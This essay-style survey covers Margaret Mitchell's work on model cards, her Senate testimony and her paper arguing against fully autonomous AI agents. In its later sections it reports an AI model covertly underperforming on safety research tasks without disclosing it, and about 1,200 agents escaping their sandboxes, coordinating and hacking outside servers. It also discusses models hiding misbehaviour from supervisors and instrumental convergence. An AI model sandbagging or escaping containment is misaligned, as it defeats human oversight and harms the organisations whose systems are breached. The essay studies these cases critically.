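- Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 cards and found some mention of safety evaluation in about 65% and of bias in about 60%, though often a superficial one. Across all the documents they studied, they counted 947 different section names, which makes it hard to compare models.
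- Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an automated tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. It found datasets for 39%, limitations for 17% and safety risks for 10%. It also found no statement of intended use anywhere, which cannot be right, so the tool probably misses some of what the cards contain.

Liang and colleagues wrote model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each, and compared these models with 92 similar ones that they left alone. Downloads of the documented models rose moderately, which gives developers a selfish reason to write cards. But none of these studies measured whether a card had stopped anyone from misusing a model.

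Large developers' reporting has gaps too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Developers' reporting on social impact was sparse, and their reporting on bias and the environment was declining. Outsiders covered bias more thoroughly, but only a developer can say with authority where its data came from or how it treated the people who moderated content. Developers told the researchers that such disclosures got low priority unless they helped adoption or compliance.

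The test scores are often hard to check. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Cards* that 96.5% of the results they catalogued lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Mitchell and colleagues had warned in the original paper that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". The evidence since then favours her later position that governments should make documentation compulsory and let outsiders check it.

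### Auditing systems and measuring data

Much of Mitchell's other work provides what a good model card would need. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which she wrote with Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others, describes how a company can audit its own system before launch. *Saving Face* (2020) warns that audits of facial recognition can hurt the people they are meant to protect, for instance by collecting their photographs without consent.

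*Measuring Data* (2022) argues that researchers should measure the contents of datasets as routinely as they test models. A 2021 study of C4, a large collection of web text, found that it contained patents, pages from US military websites and examples from the tests that researchers use to grade models. For BigScience, Mitchell and her colleagues designed a governance plan that shared control of data among the institutions hosting it and the people with rights in it.

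She has also measured outputs. *Stable Bias* (2023) tested image generators with prompts for people in various professions and found that they overrepresented white people and men. Her 2020 work on inclusion metrics measures whether a set of results, such as pictures from an image search, includes anyone the user can identify with. In 2023 she helped write the list of social impacts that Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues later used to grade developers.

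### The Senate testimony

On 17 September 2024 Mitchell testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside other former employees and insiders of AI companies. She said the industry had no mature science of how training data affects a model's behaviour, did not measure data and systems rigorously, did little due diligence before building things, and was not transparent enough about them afterwards.

Mitchell asked Congress to fund research on the neglected questions and to require documentation from companies that deploy large systems. The documentation would include an analysis of foreseeable harms, completed before development. Auditors could inspect trade secrets under confidentiality agreements. She also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, because a company can easily retaliate against an employee and claim another reason.

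She generally preferred rules about what companies must show to rules about how they must build. Her example at the hearing was a ban on inferring gender, which could stop a developer from certifying that a model does not discriminate by gender, even though the ban sounds protective (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

Mitchell offered a chart for foreseeing the effects of an AI system. One side lists the people involved, divided into intended and unintended users and intended and unintended affected people. The other side lists contexts of use, which are intended, unintended or out of scope. Intended uses should be beneficial, unintended uses have unpredictable results, and the system will not work for out-of-scope uses. Developers fill in each cell by asking who is involved and what could go well or badly.

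The testimony refers to her February 2024 article in Time, "Ethical AI Isn't to Blame for Google's Gemini Debacle", for an application. Google's Gemini had produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers, apparently because the company had tried to correct for the whiteness of generated images without allowing for historical requests. Many critics blamed ethics work for this. Mitchell blamed Google's "inexpert strategy". The chart could look like this for Gemini:

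| Context | Users | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: a modern scene, such as a group of doctors | An illustrator gets a varied group without having to ask | People whom such pictures often leave out appear in them |
| Unintended: a historical scene, or a provocation | A teacher gets a false picture of the past, and a propagandist gets material | Descendants of the Nazis' victims see the persecuted drawn as persecutors |
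| Out of scope: evidence of what a real event looked like | A journalist cannot rely on any of the images | Readers may take an invention for a record |

A request for a German soldier from the 1940s is fairly ordinary, so a team that had seriously tried to fill in the middle row would probably have thought of something like it. But the chart gives no way to rank the dangers it lists, and it depends on the imagination of whoever fills it in, so it would help least with behaviour that nobody had thought of.

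### Mitchell, Saunders and Toner

William Saunders, who had worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI, was worried about that sort of behaviour. In his *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) said a company could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. Such a system might carry out cyberattacks on its own or help someone create a biological weapon. Like Christiano two years later, he distrusted training by reward, because a more capable system might manipulate its supervisors or hide misbehaviour until it was released. At the hearing, he estimated at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years.

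Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, was less certain about timing. She said many people inside the leading companies took AGI and the possibility of extinction seriously, and that governments should not wait for scientific agreement. Mitchell was already sceptical of AGI as a goal and preferred systems built for specific tasks, because they are easier to test and control.

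Toner, Mitchell and Saunders agreed much more in their policy requests than in their forecasts. Toner asked for transparency rules, research on measurement and safety, outside audits, whistleblower protection, more expertise in government and clearer liability. Mitchell asked for most of the same things in her written testimony, including legal recourse for people harmed by AI. Saunders wanted outside testing, with the results shared, and legal protection for employees who speak up. Mitchell also agreed with Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, that the company was neglecting preparation for its next models.

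The overlap has limits. Saunders said that security holes would have let hundreds of OpenAI engineers steal the company's most advanced models, and documentation does not fix such holes. He also wanted extra requirements to apply once tests showed that a system had dangerous capabilities. A model card can report such a result, but someone still has to decide whether the company may go ahead.

### Does training data predict behaviour?

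Mitchell told the senators that "the solutions are largely the same" whether one prioritises current harms or existential risk. She reasoned that a model's behaviour follows from its training data. If the data contains pictures of children, the model can probably generate them. Likewise, she argued, a system is most likely to activate weapons and lie about it if its data contains something similar.

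She therefore wants controlled experiments in which researchers change the data, retrain the model and observe the effect, starting with small models and working up to larger ones. She compared current practice to baking without recipes, where nobody knows what each ingredient does.

There is good evidence that training data shapes how a model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. On one test of fictional dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

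But the same experiments suggest that prediction is harder than Mitchell's examples imply. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits. The data most similar to the problem generalized least, so the developers could not have predicted from an inventory of a dataset's contents how broad its effects would be.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports a more serious difficulty. The company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

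Searching a collection of web pages would not easily have revealed this behaviour, because it developed as the model learned from rewards for its own attempts. Mitchell could reply that tasks and rewards are inputs too, and that developers should document them and vary them in experiments. That seems right, but it makes her programme much larger and means giving up the simple rule that similar content in the data leads to similar behaviour. At the same hearing, Saunders had pointed to rewards as the weak spot.

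The OpenAI case supports her ideas about evaluation much more strongly. Comparing matched tasks under two descriptions is disaggregated evaluation, with results separated by context instead of by group of people. A single average would have hidden the gap between the two contexts, just as it hid the missed cancers. So "largely the same" is a fair description of the tools for finding problems and holding companies to account, but it is too optimistic about predicting problems from the data beforehand. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test could also defeat the evaluations.

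### Openness as a matter of degree

A model that can be downloaded is much easier for outsiders to examine, but it is also easier to misuse. Asked about open-source AI at the hearing, Mitchell said there was "a gradient of openness" and that developers should choose a point on it according to the foreseeable risks. At Hugging Face, she had helped introduce gating, which can require people to give personal information or show a training certificate before they can access a model or dataset.

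Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because its business is built around a platform for sharing them. Mitchell was testifying in a personal capacity, and her position is more cautious than a call to release everything. But her position would still allow the company to keep hosting most models, so its commercial interest is relevant when weighing her view.

David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who also testified, gave an example that tests her position. Stanford researchers had found that the data behind the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 included child sexual abuse material. The company Runway eventually removed its copy of the model from Hugging Face, but Harris said that many other copies remained and that Hugging Face had chosen not to remove them. Mitchell replied that she had not known this and wanted to follow it up. She added that searching for such material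 can break the law, and asked for the government's help. Harris wanted no exemptions from AI law for downloadable models, because developers cannot take a model back once they release it. Developers therefore have to gate a model, and judge which risks are foreseeable, before they first release it.

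## The case against fully autonomous AI agents

Gating controls who can obtain a model, but not what the model can do once someone connects it to an email account or a bank. In February 2025, Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli of Hugging Face proposed limiting that too. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* argues that the risk to people grows as they hand more control to an AI agent, and that nobody should hand over all of it. They revised the paper that October.

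They define AI agents as software systems "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning settings where the same action can have different results. In a podcast interview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025), Mitchell described an agent as essentially a chatbot that can do things outside the chat window. She first thought agents were hype, but came to see them as a significant step forward, largely because language models had become good at writing code.

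### Five levels of control

Developers used to have to anticipate every kind of request and write code to handle it. With a language model, they can leave some of those decisions to the system. Mitchell and her co-authors distinguish five levels according to who decides what. They adapted the scale from the announcement of smolagents, Hugging Face's own library for building agents, and first used it in a January post, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025). A trip to Lisbon might go like this at each level:

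| Level | What the model decides | What the developer decides | Booking the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Which functions exist, how they work and when they run | The program fetches a list of flights, and the model turns it into a readable summary |
| Router | When each function runs | Which functions exist and how they work | The model directs the request to the flight search or the hotel search |
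| Tool call | How a function runs, by choosing a tool and its inputs | Which functions exist and when they run | The model picks an airline's search tool and fills in the airports and dates |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and when to stop | Which functions exist | The model searches, changes the dates if fares are high, and pays through a function that the developer wrote |
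| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and it can write new functions | At most some high-level functions | No function covers a small ferry company, so the model writes a program that logs in to its website and pays with a stored card, then runs it |

### Fourteen values

To work out what people gain and lose at each level of autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They grouped the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy, and considered how each one changes as autonomy increases.

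Mitchell and her colleagues found three patterns in how risk relates to autonomy. Inherent risks, such as false statements, come from the underlying language model and are present at every level of autonomy. Amplified risks grow as autonomy increases. In a countervailing relationship, more autonomy brings both more benefit and more risk. A value can show more than one pattern. In the paper's main text, risk grows with autonomy for nine values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. The picture is mixed for the other five: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability.

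Mitchell and her co-authors worry most about safety. Robotic agents could save lives by defusing bombs, but an agent's actions can do harm in combination even when each is safe on its own. In the podcast, Mitchell gives the example of an agent that combines two common uses, summarising a person's email and posting on social media to build an audience. It could publish what a friend had written in confidence and add invented details. An agent that operates a computer the way a person does might also delete files or spend money without setting off any alarm.

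The paper compares this danger to instrumental convergence and the paperclip maximiser, two ideas closely associated with the fear of extinction. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal. An agent looking for the cheapest flight and an agent trying to win at chess could both do better with more computers. The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, takes this to an extreme. A very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would turn everything it could reach into paperclips, including what people need to live, even if it had no hatred of people, because its goal would give it no reason to stop.

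The comparison is loose, since leaking an email takes only two badly matched functions, while the paperclip maximiser gathers power because power is useful. Still, the comparison is striking in a paper by Mitchell, who thinks talk of extinction misdirects attention. She makes it without relying on longtermism or a date for AGI.

Security is the clearest reason to stop below the top level of autonomy. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. If an attacker hijacks such an agent with malicious instructions, the agent can misuse only the functions it already has, although one with access to a bank account could still drain it. A fully autonomous agent can write new code, which can create breaches its developers never foresaw.

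Greater autonomy could make work more or less efficient. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake will complete a ten-step task without error about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Someone then has to find the error and everything that followed from it. An agent that checks its work will do much better, and code is well suited to this because the agent can run tests on it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that accurate systems could save people more time as autonomy rises, so this part of their case weakens as models improve.

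### The false alarm and the recommendations

The paper ends with a nuclear close call that it dates to 1980, when American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The footnote, however, cites an article about a separate false alarm in 1979. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on live screens as a real attack, and in June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false missile counts. Either alarm shows how a trivial fault could have led to catastrophe if nobody had checked.

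But the warning computers were not writing their own code. The episode is a good argument for keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions, but whether a decision is irreversible is separate from how autonomous the system is. A system that could only choose between "stand down" and "launch" would be a router, the second-lowest level of autonomy, yet it would be far more dangerous than a trip planner that writes its own code on an isolated computer.

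Mitchell and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Developers and users should adopt clear levels of autonomy, so that people know what kind of system they are dealing with.
- Developers and policymakers should build ways for people to keep control, including reliable overrides and firm limits on where an agent can operate.
- Researchers should find methods to verify that an agent stays within its limits and cannot override them.

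On the third, Mitchell wants a safety guarantee comparable to the one provided by differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much published results can reveal about any one person. She argues that models built for one task would also help, because a model that has learned nothing about a domain is unlikely to do something unexpected there.

Some researchers want full autonomy because they think "complete agents" would help explain human intelligence or make up for human irrationality. Others want AGI to help solve climate change and hunger, and many assume that it would be fully autonomous. The paper argues that if people do develop AGI, they should always keep some control over it. Philip Reiner, who interviewed Mitchell for the podcast, saw a contradiction in this, since full autonomy seemed to him to be the point of AGI. Moments earlier, Mitchell had said that pursuing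 AGI is in tension with making agents safe, because AGI is supposed to find solutions that people haven't thought of, while making an agent safe requires people to anticipate every solution it might find. She answered Reiner by arguing for openness, which lets independent auditors examine a system's code and devise tests that nobody else had thought of.

Expecting people to anticipate every solution an agent might find seems too demanding. A spending limit works whether or not anyone foresees what the agent will try to buy, and a mathematician can check a proof without having predicted it. But people do have to anticipate how an agent might get around the limit itself.

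Mitchell does not expect developers to follow her advice. She told the Institute for Security and Technology that she thinks companies will deploy fully autonomous agents without any human constraints. She once assumed nobody would let a system run untrusted code unsupervised, partly because she knew how much damage a short command can do. She had lost three months of work by deleting the wrong directory.

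### Which agents would the ban cover?

The paper defines the top level differently in its table and its text. The table includes any system in which a model "creates & executes new code", while the text adds that the system does so "beyond predefined constraints". By 2026 this difference matters a great deal, because programmers routinely let agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code write a program, run it, look at the errors and try again.

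The table's definition makes all such agents fully autonomous, but under the text's definition it depends on the setup. An agent is probably acceptable if it works on a copy of the project on an isolated machine with no internet connection, or if it has to ask before running each command. The same agent would be banned if its user gave it stored passwords, internet access and permission to run anything unattended. A ban on developing fully autonomous agents would therefore largely restrict how people deploy agents.

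The main type of agent in Hugging Face's smolagents library acts by writing and running Python code, which puts it at the top of an autonomy scale that Mitchell and her colleagues borrowed from the library's own announcement. In All Tech Is Human's podcast *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, she defended smolagents on the grounds that it uses a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, and teaches developers how to keep human oversight. But she also said that an agent can be fully autonomous within a sandbox, and that the highest risk comes from agents without one.

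So Mitchell uses "fully autonomous" more broadly when speaking than in the text of her paper. Together, the paper's title and her spoken definition would rule out a product her employer distributes. The narrower definition is more reasonable and seems to be what she means, but the five-level scale can't express it because the scale doesn't record whether a sandbox exists.

Other scales deal with this better. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A coding agent would change levels if its user stopped approving its commands. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the code that runs an agent for its impact and the oversight it allows. A router that could launch missiles would presumably get a very bad score for impact.

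### Is there really no clear benefit?

Mitchell and colleagues found "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents", but their appendix lists benefits at the highest level of autonomy, including complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems. They address this tension in their article for MIT Technology Review, *Why handing over total control to AI agents would be a huge mistake* (2025). They describe agents that could help people with low vision or limited use of their hands, or route traffic during an evacuation, and argue that people can have these benefits without "surrendering complete human control". They are therefore arguing that full autonomy adds little that a constrained agent could not provide.

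That may be true, but testing it would mean giving the same tasks to agents with and without constraints and comparing the results. The paper doesn't do this, nor does it count accidents at each level of autonomy. Its central finding, that risk rises with autonomy, is a careful judgement based on what people have written about agents. The February version isn't entirely consistent in its judgements. The main text treats equity as mixed and humanlikeness as a rising risk, while the appendix reverses them.

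Others have reached a similar conclusion, which matters because four researchers at one company might share a blind spot. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) offers 12 arguments for this view and answers six objections. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 pause letter that Mitchell criticised, has also warned that on the current path of building agents, "we are basically playing Russian roulette with humanity" (quoted in the Boston Global Forum's *Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?*).

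Adewumi and colleagues cite a count of AI incidents in the news, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose sharply to over 600 after February 2023. This count doesn't supply the evidence Mitchell lacks, because it doesn't separate incidents by level of autonomy. The rise also came soon after the launch of ChatGPT, when many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it.

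The best argument for greater autonomy is speed. Adewumi and colleagues describe the view that human involvement is a bottleneck and that removing it would speed up progress. They reply that this would make people redundant and deprive them of a sense of value, but that is a weak answer to someone waiting for a medical treatment. Mitchell acknowledges that military decisions sometimes have to be made within milliseconds and that automation helps, though she hopes a person will always be involved. Approving every step would also burden the disabled users she wants agents to help, and anyone who gets fifty approval requests in an afternoon will probably stop reading them.

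None of this requires an agent without limits. A traveller can set a budget and a list of permitted websites, then leave the agent alone until it has booked the trip. Mitchell would call that agent semi-autonomous. She disagrees with people who want to remove the limits as well, such as those who defend fully autonomous weapons. Adewumi and colleagues mention a 2022 paper by Riesen that makes a moral case for such weapons if they reliably obey the laws of war. They object that it doesn't explain whose laws these would be or how anyone would validate the weapons' reliability.

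### The break-in at Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (Fernández-Macías, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, about 1,200 agents escaped the sandboxes where OpenAI was training and testing them. They found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet, and hacked some of OpenAI's important servers and Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell works. They did this at first to solve training tasks and later to complete a test of hacking ability. OpenAI cleaned the systems between the two phases, but training had already reinforced the behaviour.

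*Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) explains that companies run hacking tests without the safeguards they build into consumer products, and rely on isolation to protect the public. OpenAI announced the break-in in late July. Fuller details came out a month later in two reports, one by OpenAI and one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, saw strong evidence of danger in the agents' actions, which he called "very scary and misaligned" in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026). He was especially worried by how the agents communicated and by "a kind of selflessness" in how they acted as a group. He became much more worried that people could lose a conflict with machines.

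Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames OpenAI for not restricting the agents properly. Higgins argues that the agents followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators who panicked were repeating the industry's own story about powerful agents. Marie Boran (2026) had made a similar complaint in March, in *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions*, about reactions to a different study in which researchers gave agents email accounts and the ability to run commands. Boran wanted people to concentrate on guardrails instead of dystopian stories.

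Weak restrictions help to explain how the agents got out, but not why they then broke into other systems. Fernández-Macías argues that the agents were obeying people when they broke containment, because they did it to serve a goal they had been assigned, and that responsibility therefore stays with whoever set the goal and the limits. This is persuasive about blame, but an agent that will break into another company to finish its task is dangerous even if it never forms a goal of its own. Such behaviour is expected under instrumental convergence, in which an ordinary task gives an agent a reason to seek more access.

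The incident also tests the two definitions of full autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues define a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. If Fernández-Macías is right, the agents did not develop their own objectives, so this definition excludes one of the most serious cases so far. Mitchell's definition fits the incident better, because the agents acted beyond the constraints that people had set for them.

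But the agents started out inside those constraints, because OpenAI had put them in sandboxes. A ban on building unconstrained agents would have stopped the project only if OpenAI also had to prove beforehand that the sandboxes would contain them. That makes verification the most important of the paper's three recommendations. Mitchell had said in 2025 that sandboxes were "not bulletproof", and that even agents with good individual guardrails "might still combine in problematic ways".

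The incident is weaker evidence about everyday coding agents because OpenAI was deliberately testing the ability to hack and had removed consumer safeguards, and most programmers do neither. Nobody can tell from one such case how often an agent would try to escape an ordinary sandbox while doing an ordinary task.
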